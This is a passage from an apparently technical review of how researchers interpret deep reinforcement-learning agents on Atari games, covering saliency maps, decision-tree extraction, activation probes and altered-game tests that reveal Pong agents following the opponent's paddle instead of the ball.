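The same paper contains a clearer case of a spurious cue, in an image classifier. Its maps of horse pictures were brightest in a corner, where about a fifth of the horse images carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier became much less confident in the label "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". The map suggested where to look, and these two edits established that the classifier relied on the tag.

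### Adding up saliency for each object

Reading maps by eye, a few frames at a time, makes it easy to choose frames that fit a story. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces this with one number per object. The researchers assembled 50 inputs for each game, in which every object was visible and none overlapped, and used them for all agents and all stages of training. For each input x, they ran LRP from the output to the last hidden layer and kept the set S of neurons that together held at least 90% of the relevance. They then traced each of those neurons back to the pixels. The attention on an object o is

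h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k∈S R_k(x) · Σ_p∈o R_p^(k)(x),

where N is the number of inputs, R_k(x) is the relevance of neuron k, and R_p^(k)(x) is how much of neuron k's activity goes back to pixel p. The innermost sum adds up the pixels of the object. Comparing the results across objects gives each one's share of the attention.

Unlike the Breakout measure of Lapuschkin and colleagues, h does not divide by area, so it favors large objects. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their own Pong game, its share was higher even in an untrained network. A figure such as 60% for the bricks is therefore hard to interpret alone. Comparing two agents on the same inputs is safer, because the objects are the same size for both.

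The main comparison covered Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents for each of four algorithms: PPO, DQN, A2C (a close relative of A3C) and QR-DQN (a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of future rewards). A statistical test measured how well the attention profiles separated by algorithm, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It gave 0.80 in Pong, 0.90 in Breakout, 0.88 in Space Invaders and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. All four results had p = 0.01, the lowest value possible because the test compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones. Agents with similar scores often had quite different profiles. An "algorithm" here includes its usual settings, so the learning rule may not explain all of the difference.

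Breakout provided a test of whether the profiles meant anything for behaviour. At the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, and A2C and PPO about 20%. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

Δr = (changed score − normal score) / normal score.

Δr approached −1, an almost total loss of score, for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, and no algorithm's score fell measurably. The losses therefore came specifically from changing the bricks, and the profiles had correctly indicated which agents were vulnerable.

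They also found that part of the cause was the size of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN sample repeatedly as they learn. Enlarging the buffer raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker. The bricks are still not a spurious cue, because a good Breakout player needs to take account of them. The agents probably failed because their networks could not properly process bricks of an unfamiliar shade.

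The three versions of the custom Pong game tested the influence of reward:

| Version | Second ball | Reward from the second ball | Ball with most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | – | The only ball |
| Distractor | Yes | None | First ball |
| Dual | Yes | +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss | Second ball |

The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version, and the profiles of the Distractor and Dual agents separated almost completely, at 0.97 on the same scale. Dual agents may have favoured the second ball because every hit earned a reward, while the first ball earned one only when the opponent missed. To check the maps against behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference.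 Distractor agents still gave some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes went after it.

The opponent in this game is programmed to place its paddle at the height of the first ball, so the most important cue for the Pong shortcut, the opponent's paddle, was always present. But the behavioural test compared the first ball with the second, not with the opponent's paddle. The profiles include attention to that paddle, but like the maps from Delfosse and colleagues, they can't distinguish an agent that aims for the ball from one that copies the opponent.

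When the researchers sped up the ball but not the paddles, agents gave much more attention to their own paddle, eventually more than to the opponent's. The researchers suggest that a faster ball leaves less room for error in placing the paddle. An agent's own paddle may therefore appear bright on a saliency map partly because the timing is tight.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes an earlier attempt to quantify saliency maps. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared perturbation maps of PPO agents with records of where people look when they play Atari games. The agents' maps became more like the human gaze patterns during training, and greater similarity was associated with higher scores. This suggests that good agents tend to depend on the regions people watch,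 but it is weak evidence against a shortcut, because an agent may use the same region for a different purpose. For example, a person may glance at the opponent to plan a shot, while an agent uses the same pixels to find the ball.

### How often researchers test what they read into maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps of reinforcement-learning agents. From 90 papers they collected 46 claims, which came from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went further and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with any additional experimental evidence. One of those three consisted of more saliency maps from further games, so just two of the 46 claims had led anyone to change the input and see what the agent did. (The own-paddle finding is among their examples,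 although they place it in Breakout.)

Some claims based on saliency maps were too vague for any experiment to refute. One said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating separately which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. They also object to making maps by blurring patches of the frame. Blurring changes the pixels but not the game state, and it produces an image the game could never draw, so the network's response may be a poor guide to normal play. They preferred to change the game state and let the game draw the new frame, which they did with Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games.

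Atrey and colleagues used A2C agents in their three experiments. In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. They then moved the bricks and tunnel sideways, and in some tests moved the ball and paddle too. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the map should have been bright around the tunnel wherever it was, but the brightness depended on the tunnel's position. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it might still have learned to aim at a gap in the one place where it usually made one. The experiment also measured only where the map was bright after the change, not where the agent sent the ball.

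The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the accumulated reward, typically because the agent died early, and random numbers and resets clearly hurt performance. Yet the saliency of the display over time remained much the same in every condition. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

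Atrey and colleagues present this as a failure of saliency maps, and the map did fail to predict the agent's behaviour. But it correctly marked a part of the screen that a good player could ignore and that affected this agent's play when altered. It couldn't show what the agent used the number for, or which alterations would do the most harm.

In the third experiment, the researchers found that an impression formed from watching saliency videos of Amidar was a misreading. Enemies had seemed to become brighter as they came closer to the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. But when the researchers measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, only two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant relationship, and these were weak and in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies closer to the player or further away, no significant relationship remained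 for any of the five.

A saliency map may also depend mostly on the picture and hardly on what the network has learned. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the standard source for this criticism, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Objects on an Atari screen have sharp edges against a plain background, so a method that mainly picks out edges would mark the ball and both paddles for almost any network, even an untrained one, and the map would look sensible.

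The attention profiles are partial evidence that the saliency maps do more than detect edges. The 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in a profile must come from the network's weights. The shares of saliency changed a great deal and ended up different for different algorithms and rewards, which an edge detector could not produce. The researchers got the same main results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, although the exact shares varied and these three methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background in the custom Pong game. They added the tests with recoloured bricks and a choice between two balls to address the objection from Atrey and colleagues.

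These controls show that the profiles reflect learning and, in two games, agree with behaviour. However, someone still has to decide beforehand what counts as an object, and a sum over an object's pixels can hide relations that an agent might depend on, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle.

### What a bright or dim object means

Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting what to test. For instance, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that several of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track emptied corridors as a proxy for Pac-Man's position and did not track the ghosts. This prompted them to examine the reward, and they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps did not prove that the missing penalty explained the agents' behavior, but anyone can check that the game's reward has no such penalty.

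Saliency on the opponent's paddle in Pong is hard to interpret partly because perturbation saliency squares the change in the action scores, which discards its direction. If one agent moves towards the opponent's height and another moves away from it to aim at the open side, blurring the opponent's paddle may change both agents' scores by the same amount. Their maps would then be equally bright there, even though only the first agent is using the opponent to find the ball.

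An object that is dim on a saliency map may still matter to the policy. Suppose that a policy moves its paddle to the larger of b and e, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and that the two are equal. If erasing an object makes the network treat its height as zero, erasing either one leaves the larger value unchanged, so both get a saliency of zero. Yet the policy fails if both disappear. Since the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height in ordinary Pong, a map that blurs one patch at a time could miss an agent's dependence on either. This may also be why the ball was so dim in the map from Greydanus and colleagues. Blurring both objects at once would show whether the agent can use either in place of the other, and moving them to different heights would show which one it follows.

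## What readable policies and internal probes show

A saliency map can highlight the opponent's paddle in Pong without showing what the network uses it for. An agent with readable decision rules can show this. Delfosse and colleagues built such agents, called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), and discovered the opponent-paddle shortcut by reading the rules of one that played Pong. Other researchers keep the original network and test what information its activations contain, but this is weaker evidence about which cues the network relies on.

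### From the screen to named quantities

A SCoBot splits the policy into stages that pass only named quantities to each other. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with a class (such as "ball"), current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation. The list came from OCAtari in these experiments, but the design also allows a detector that works from the image.

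Hand-written functions then compute relations from the list, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects along one axis. Training does not change these functions. In Pong, the relations include the vertical distances from the agent's paddle to the ball and to the opponent's paddle.

A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units receives the relations and object properties and picks an action. Delfosse and colleagues trained it with PPO for 20 million frames. The inputs have names, but the policy is still hard to read because the network mixes them through thousands of weights. The last step therefore replaces the network with a decision tree. Each node compares one input with a threshold to determine which node comes next, and the final node gives the action.

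The relations matter more to a tree than to a network. A tree can check whether the opponent is more than 5 pixels above the agent's paddle with one test if the vertical distance is an input. Without that input, it has to approximate the comparison with many separate tests on the two absolute heights. When the researchers removed the relations, the tree agents got worse in six of nine games. The networks could compute the differences themselves, and their scores fell significantly only in Seaquest.

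### Copying a network into a tree

The conversion uses VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. The trained network plays some games, and the algorithm records every state along with the action the network chose.
2. A standard tree-learning method, CART, fits a tree to these pairs.
3. The tree plays the next games. The algorithm records the states that come up, but labels each one with the action the network would have chosen there.
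4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to the old ones, fits a new tree and goes back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

Letting the tree play the game matters because an imperfect copy of the network drifts into positions that the network never reached, and the training data must include examples of what to do there.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. It samples each state s in proportion to

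V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward the network expects from acting as it normally would, and the minimum is the reward it expects after the worst available action. As an invented example, suppose that the ball is about to reach the agent, the usual action is worth 0.8 and the worst is worth −0.9. This state has weight 1.7. If the ball is moving away and the values are 0.80 and 0.78, the weight is 0.02, so the tree trains on the urgent state 85 times as often. PPO doesn't learn Q-values, so for such networks VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead.

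The weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes from a DQN agent that always won 21 to 0 at Pong, and the tree did the same over 50 games. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

### The Pong decision path

For any state, a person can follow the tests from the top of the tree down to the action. Delfosse and colleagues give an example from Skiing, where the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. This is sensible because the skier has to pass between two flags.

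Their example from Pong was more surprising. The agent based its actions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent moves, and they discovered that it follows the ball with a small delay.

The agent's score did not reveal this flaw. The SCoBot averaged 17.2 points over three training runs, slightly more than the 16.4 averaged by a PPO agent trained on pixels, though the difference is well within the variation between runs (1.9 and 1.5 points).

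### How far the tree supports the finding

The path shows exactly how the tree chooses an action in that state, but it is less direct evidence about the network that the tree copied. CART chooses the test that best separates the recorded actions, and in ordinary Pong the distance to the opponent and the distance to the ball are nearly equal. Even if the network aims at the average of the opponent's height and the ball's height, the tree might use only the opponent's, because the ball's height adds little information after that test.

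But the opponent's appearance in the path suggests that the network relied at least partly on the opponent. If the network had simply followed the ball, the distance to the ball would have predicted its actions almost perfectly, and the distance to the opponent would have predicted them slightly less well because of the delay. CART should then have split on the distance to the ball instead.

A copy can also have flaws that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues showed this in a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. But when they used a theorem prover to check every starting position they allowed, it found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and the prover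 found no further failures.

The inputs a designer chooses also limit what a tree can reveal. The 769-node Pong tree received only the motion of the ball and of the agent's own paddle, while the DQN agent it copied received whole images, including the opponent. If that agent had been following the opponent, the tree would have learned to imitate it using the ball, and anyone reading the tree would have concluded that the agent played Pong as intended. Delfosse and colleagues could find the shortcut only because their unguided agent received both distances.

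The tree's size is another limitation. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 endpoints if every test has two outcomes, but *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* prints the path to only one of them for Pong. The ball might matter more on other paths, for example when it is close to the agent's paddle. Counting how often a test on the ball changes the action over whole games would be stronger evidence. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about VIPER's larger trees, in which a person can trace the rules behind any one action but cannot work through the whole tree to predict what the agent will do.

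Finally, the tree belongs to an agent that receives object positions. A pixel agent has different inputs and weights, and because the ball and the opponent are almost equally useful cues, it could learn to rely on a different one. Delfosse and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of agent on versions of Pong with an invisible or motionless opponent (described in a later section).

### Reading a small network directly

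Researchers can also make the network itself small enough to read, which avoids the risk that a copy differs from the original. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained a Pong policy on six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity along each axis. During training they penalised large weights, especially between distant units, and afterwards they deleted the weights close to zero. The ordinary network had 435 parameters, but one with only 37 could still win every game with the full 21 points.

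Soligo and colleagues report that the sparse structure shows the same reliance on the opponent's position. This is useful support because they used their own version of the game and no decision tree. However, the penalty may have contributed to the result. When two inputs carry the same information, a network incurs a smaller penalty by dropping one, even if an ordinary network would use both. The opponent in their game also keeps its paddle aligned with the ball, as in the original, so the two cues were again almost interchangeable. Networks that they retrained without the opponent's position could still win every game, so the task did not require it.

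### Probing for the ball

Most Atari agents are too large to read like this. Researchers can instead use a probe, a simple model that tries to predict some fact about the game from the network's activations. A linear probe predicts

ŷ = w · h + c,

where h is the list of activations in one layer, and w and c are fitted to examples. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the ball's height accurately on new frames, then the layer contains information about the ball's height in an easily readable form.

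*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) used probes to compare Pong agents trained against different opponents. The standard DQN agent trained for 45 million steps against the built-in opponent. The Pool agent played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself from a queue of five, with a new version added every 250,000 steps. In Chainer, which started from the standard DQN agent, each new agent played its immediate predecessor until it averaged more than 15 points over 10 games, then became the opponent for its successor.

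The probe received the 512 activations of the network's final hidden layer and predicted where the ball would arrive on the agent's side, on a scale from 0 to 82 pixels. The researchers fitted it on 10,000 frames and tested it on another 10,000, all from the 30 steps before the ball arrived. The table adds the square root of the mean squared error, a typical error in pixels.

| Agent | Mean squared error | Typical error (pixels) | R² |
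|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 276.97 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| Pool | 211.84 | 14.6 | 0.55 |
| Chainer | 202.41 | 14.2 | 0.57 |

R² is the share of the variation in landing positions that the probe accounts for. The R² values imply that the landing positions had a variance of about 470, so a probe that ignored the network and always guessed the average position would have a typical error of about 22 pixels. The typical error falls to 17 pixels when the probe reads the standard agent's activations and to 14 when it reads the Chainer agent's. He and colleagues instead compare the probes' errors with a mean squared error of about 1,600 for random guessing, which makes all three probes look very accurate. The self-play agents have more readable information about the ball, but the difference is modest and comes from one network of each kind.

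The agents differed much more in how hard they were to beat. To measure this, the researchers froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it. Opponents of the standard agent reached a perfect score of 21 within about a million steps. The later Pool and Chainer agents still held their opponents to lower scores after six million steps. These later agents also beat the standard agent easily, with the last Chainer agent averaging 20 points against it and the last Pool agent 20.4.

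We would expect these results if the standard agent followed the opponent's paddle. A learning opponent need not keep its paddle level with the ball, so the cue becomes unreliable, and agents that trained against such opponents would have had to use the ball. But the results have other explanations. The standard agent had learned a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return, and it may have had few other skills to use against a different player. It had also never encountered the positions that other opponents create. He and colleagues did not test whether any of their agents used the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

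### Why a probe can mislead

A probe can predict the ball's position even if the network contains no separate information about the ball. Suppose a layer stores only the height of the opponent's paddle. In random play, that height has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's current height, so a linear probe on the layer could predict the ball's height with an R² of about 0.99. Testing whether a layer encodes the ball or only the paddle requires frames in which the two are at different heights. He and colleagues do not specify which opponent played in their probe frames, so some of the predictive power may have come from its paddle.

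A probe can do fairly well even on an untrained network, because random weights preserve much of the information in an image. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports an R² of 0.41 for people's positions with an untrained vision network, and 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. For smaller animals, the untrained network reached only 0.17. Those images are very different from Pong, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the DQN results, but they show why a probe study needs an untrained network for comparison, which He and colleagues did not include.

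In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 games to find which bytes of the console's memory hold facts such as an object's position. These bytes give a correct label for every frame. Pong has six labels: two coordinates for the ball, one for each paddle, and the two scores. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict each byte from the network's activations and measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect prediction.

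Probes for the game state averaged an F1 of 0.09 on a PPO agent trained on Pong for 50 million frames and 0.10 on an untrained network. Yet a PPO agent with that much training scored the maximum 21 points in the same experiments. A network trained directly on the labels reached 0.87, so the state was readable in principle. Across all 22 games, the trained agents averaged 0.27 and the untrained networks 0.38.

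The Pong agent may still have had information about the ball. The classifier had to predict the exact value of each byte, so a guess that was off by one pixel counted as wrong. A policy also doesn't need to store the ball's absolute height if it stores the distance between the ball and its paddle, or just which of them is higher. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the results do show that an agent can play perfectly while a standard probe finds almost nothing, so a poor probe result is not good evidence that the agent ignores the ball.

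### Information that is present but unused

A policy may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose a layer stores the ball's height b and the opponent's height e, and the rest of the network moves the paddle towards e. A probe can read b perfectly, but changing b has no effect on the action. The network may have kept b because it helps to predict reward, or because training never removed it.

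A better test changes the activations and checks whether the agent's action changes as expected. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses both ordinary probes and this kind of test in artificial tasks. The researchers shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a different state, and check whether the agent's preferred action changes to suit that state. They compare this with an equally large shift in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance might change the action.

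*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied a similar method to networks that simulate Atari games rather than to policies that play them. Linear probes recovered the ball's position in Pong with an R² of 0.97 in one simulator, IRIS, and 0.98 in another, DIAMOND. A simulator needs this position to draw the next frame, but a policy may not need it. In Breakout, shifting IRIS's activations along the directions found by the probes changed its predictions by amounts that closely tracked the size of the shift (correlations of at least 0.96), so IRIS was using this information.

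In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Pong agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, so only the later layers could learn, and then switched off individual units. One agent reached expert scores with three active units out of 64 in the first trainable layer. Two of the three clearly distinguished the agent's choices of up, down and stay. The third carried almost no information about the choice, yet setting it to zero cut the average score from 19.4 to 7.4.

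Norton explains that this unit helps to predict reward. This explanation is incomplete, because the reward prediction does not influence the agent's actions after training. The layers that choose the action must also depend on the unit, perhaps in combination with the other two units. So a unit that looks irrelevant on its own can be essential to the policy. Norton did not match the three units to objects on the screen, so the experiment does not show whether this agent followed the ball or the opponent.

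To answer that question by editing activations, a researcher would also have to fit the probe on frames where the opponent is frozen or placed at random, so that the edit changes only the ball's height. In ordinary Pong, a probe for the ball's height (b) can put half its weight on b and half on the opponent's height (e) and still be almost perfectly accurate. Shifting the activations along that direction would move both heights at once, and the paddle would follow whichever one the policy used.

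## Testing Pong agents by hiding or freezing the opponent

In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the ball moves almost identically to one that follows the opponent's paddle. To find out which cue an agent follows, researchers alter the game so that the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues used two such versions to check the shortcut they had first found in a decision tree. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Most agents trained on ordinary Pong lose heavily in these versions. This is good evidence that they depend on the opponent's paddle, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much or in what way.

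### Changing a game without its source code

The source code of Atari's proprietary games is not public, so researchers can't simply rewrite the opponent's script. HackAtari, the software that produces the altered games, changes the console's working memory instead. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of this memory, which hold the positions, speeds and colours that make up the game's current state. Earlier projects, including OCAtari, had worked out what many of these bytes represent, and HackAtari writes to the same bytes.

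Delfosse and colleagues explain the method in *HackAtari* with Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into each of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into each of them makes the cars drive in a column. The software has to repeat these edits at every step because the game keeps updating its memory. It makes other edits, such as loading a different level, only once, when a new game starts.

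Finding the right cell can take trial and error. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the opponent's height. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 does nothing because the program doesn't use that value and replaces it at the next step.

After a memory edit, the game's own code still draws the frame, so every object stays sharp, unlike with blurring. The edits also take very little computing time, so researchers can train agents on an altered game about as fast as on the original.

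### Freezing the opponent

To make LazyEnemy, Blüml and colleagues first found the cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving right, towards the agent. At each step, if the speed is positive, the software resets the opponent's height to its previous value, which cancels any movement the script has just made. If the speed is negative, the opponent follows the ball as usual. The 2024 version had the same effect but inferred the ball's direction by comparing its position in successive steps.

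Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60, and the ball bounces off a wall and reaches the agent's side at height 150. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle would follow the ball and end up near 150, but in LazyEnemy it stays at 60. An agent that copies the opponent's height moves to 60 and misses by 90 pixels, while an agent that follows the ball is unaffected.

LazyEnemy therefore makes the cue misleading at the moment when the agent has to place its paddle, whereas NoEnemy only removes it.

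The altered game should also be slightly easier to win. When the agent returns the ball, an ordinary opponent is already level with the ball, but a lazy one has to start from wherever it last hit it. PPO agents can learn to win the altered game. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained on LazyEnemy averaged 18.1 points in it, compared with 16.0 for agents that trained and played on ordinary Pong.

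### Hiding the opponent

NoEnemy hides the opponent's paddle from the agent, but the paddle still follows the ball and hits it back as usual. An agent that works from pixels receives an image without the left paddle. For an object-centric agent, which receives a list of objects, the software removes the opponent from the list.

Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents that worked from pixels and SCoBots that worked from object positions. Both kinds had trained on ordinary Pong for 20 million frames and scored slightly above the human reference there, at about 105% and 107% on the human-normalised scale. On NoEnemy, both fell to roughly 0%, about the level of random play. DQN agents' scores dropped similarly. One DQN agent easily beat the opponent in ordinary Pong but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. The saliency maps of the PPO and DQN agents had marked the ball and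 both paddles, so they did not reveal that the agents would fail this way.

When the researchers removed the opponent from a SCoBot's inputs before training, the agent learned to play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy by returning steep shots that the opponent has difficulty catching. The original agents therefore failed because of what they had learned, even though their inputs contained the information they needed.

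### Scores against the frozen opponent

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues repeated the LazyEnemy test with six kinds of pixel-based agent, all trained only on ordinary Pong. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results from 30 games and three random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the performance change, calculated from these rounded scores with the formula explained below.

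| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 [17, 19] | −15 [−17, −12] | −86% |
| C51 | 5 [4, 6] | −13 [−15, −8] | −70% |
| PPO | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 [19, 20] | −18 [−19, −17] | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 [18, 20] | −16 [−18, −12] | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] | −10% |

A PPO agent that used to win about 21 to 3 now loses about 21 to 6. In the earlier test by Delfosse and colleagues, the scores of PPO agents with far less training (10 million steps) fell from 16.0 to −12.6. The extra training on ordinary Pong evidently did not remove the weakness.

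Performance change compares how far above random play an agent scores in the two versions:

performance change = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|.

M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each measured in the modified game (mod) and the original (orig). A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play. Blüml and colleagues measured random play at −20.62 in both versions of Pong, so the two random scores cancel in the numerator. For PPO,

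(−15 − 18) / (18 + 20.62) = −33 / 38.62 ≈ −85%,

and for IMPALA,

(6 − 9) / (9 + 20.62) = −3 / 29.62 ≈ −10%.

Even IMPALA's small drop is uncertain. The confidence interval for its LazyEnemy score corresponds to anything from a 27% drop to a 3% gain. That interval also overlaps with the one for ordinary Pong, so IMPALA may not have got worse.

### How people did

Blüml and colleagues also had people play 15 minutes of ordinary Pong and then 15 minutes of LazyEnemy, after a practice period on the ordinary game. Their average score was −15.19 [−18, −10] in the original and −12.2 [−17, −6] in the altered version. By the same formula, this is a gain of

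(−12.2 + 15.19) / (−15.19 + 20.62) ≈ 55%.

The percentage is large mainly because the players started close to random play. They won about three more points per game, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Everyone also played LazyEnemy last, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. A smaller study in *HackAtari* found similar results, with averages of −13.7 and −12.2.

These results support the claim that freezing the opponent doesn't make Pong harder for people. The participants lost heavily in both versions, and their score in the ordinary game was close to the PPO agents' −15 on LazyEnemy. Unlike the participants, the agents had been winning easily before the change.

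### Three explanations for the drop

Blüml and colleagues argue that if a change makes a game easier for people, an agent that fails must have learned the wrong policy. As with colour changes, though, the agent may have failed just because its inputs are unfamiliar or because the skills it learned no longer apply. The researchers also acknowledge that the size of a drop in performance is hard to interpret without a standard measure of how difficult each change is.

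Delfosse and colleagues favour the explanation that the agent uses the opponent's vertical position in place of the ball's. If so, the agent has no target when the opponent is hidden, and it goes to the wrong place when the opponent is frozen.

The agent may also use both the ball's height b and the opponent's height e, which works only when the two agree. In the simplest case, it aims for the weighted average described earlier, αb + (1 − α)e. A more complicated network might not aim for any point between the two, and could behave erratically because mismatched heights never came up in training.

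Or the agent may depend on familiar rallies, having learned a winning shot that works when the opponent starts level with the ball and practiced little else. A lazy opponent starts from a different place, so it sends back different shots. The agent could then lose even while following the ball correctly.

NoEnemy is strong evidence that the agents depend on more than familiar rallies. The invisible opponent follows its normal script, so the same actions by the agent lead to the same rallies as in ordinary Pong, but the agents can't return the ball. However, a picture without a left paddle is also unfamiliar, so the NoEnemy result alone could mean that the network fails on strange input. LazyEnemy helps with this problem because every object is present and looks normal. *HackAtari* points out that changes of this kind introduce no new pixel values. Only the combination of a moving ball and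 a motionless opponent is new.

Substitution and mixture both explain the failures in NoEnemy and LazyEnemy with a single cause, dependence on the opponent's paddle. Without that dependence, the failures would need two separate causes. For example, the agents might fail in NoEnemy because the images are unfamiliar and in LazyEnemy because the rallies are unfamiliar. This is possible but less plausible, particularly since the decision tree that Delfosse and colleagues extracted also used the distance to the opponent.

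### Why the scores cannot separate substitution from mixture

A fall of 85% doesn't show that the agent depended almost entirely on the opponent, as a rough calculation makes clear. An agent that aims for αb + (1 − α)e misses the ball's height by (1 − α) times the gap between b and e. Its paddle allows an error of 8 pixels, so it returns the ball only if the gap is at most 8/(1 − α) pixels.

Suppose that, in LazyEnemy, the two heights are unrelated when the ball arrives and each is spread evenly over 156 pixels. Suppose also, as in an earlier example, that each return wins the point with probability 0.2 and the opponent otherwise sends the ball back. If the agent returns a share p of the balls, it wins 0.2p/(1 − p) points for each point it loses. This gives:

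| Weight on the ball (α) | Largest gap it can handle | Balls returned | Score against 21 points for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 pixels | 10% | −20.5 |
| 0.5 | 16 pixels | 19% | −20.0 |
| 0.8 | 40 pixels | 45% | −17.6 |
| 0.9 | 80 pixels | 76% | −7.5 |

Under these assumptions, an agent that bases 80% of its aim on the ball still loses about 21 to 3, a score of −18. The five agents that collapsed scored between −13 and −18, so they might have been relying heavily on the ball.

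These assumptions are crude, though, and the scores are compatible with a wide range of weights. A flat shot arrives near the height where the opponent hit it, so the position of a frozen paddle still partly predicts where the ball will arrive. An agent that only copied the opponent would then return more balls than the table indicates, and might also reach −15. The probability of 0.2 is also invented, and is probably too low for an opponent that starts out of position. With a probability of 0.5, a score of −15 would correspond to a weight on the ball between 0.5 and 0.8.

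An agent's performance in NoEnemy doesn't show how much it relies on the ball either. A network with a fixed set of inputs still needs a number for the missing paddle's height. If that number is zero, an agent with α = 0.8 aims for 0.8b, which is wrong by 7 pixels when the ball is at height 34 and by 38 pixels when it is at 190. The agent would therefore miss at almost every height, despite relying mostly on the ball. Pixel-based agents don't receive the height as a number, but their networks could make a similar error when the paddle disappears.

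The agents fell to random level on NoEnemy, so they needed the opponent's paddle to play well, but they may also have been using the ball.

### The agents that kept winning

The IMPALA agent trained on ordinary Pong and still beat a lazy opponent without further training. This is evidence against the idea that the altered rallies are too unfamiliar for any agent trained that way. It also shows that ordinary Pong doesn't force agents to depend on the opponent as heavily as the other five did. Blüml and colleagues conclude from all their games that agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm, but the IMPALA agent's Pong result in their table appears to be an exception.

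IMPALA's weaker play in ordinary Pong doesn't by itself explain the exception, since C51 scored even lower there, at 5 points, and still lost 18 points on LazyEnemy.

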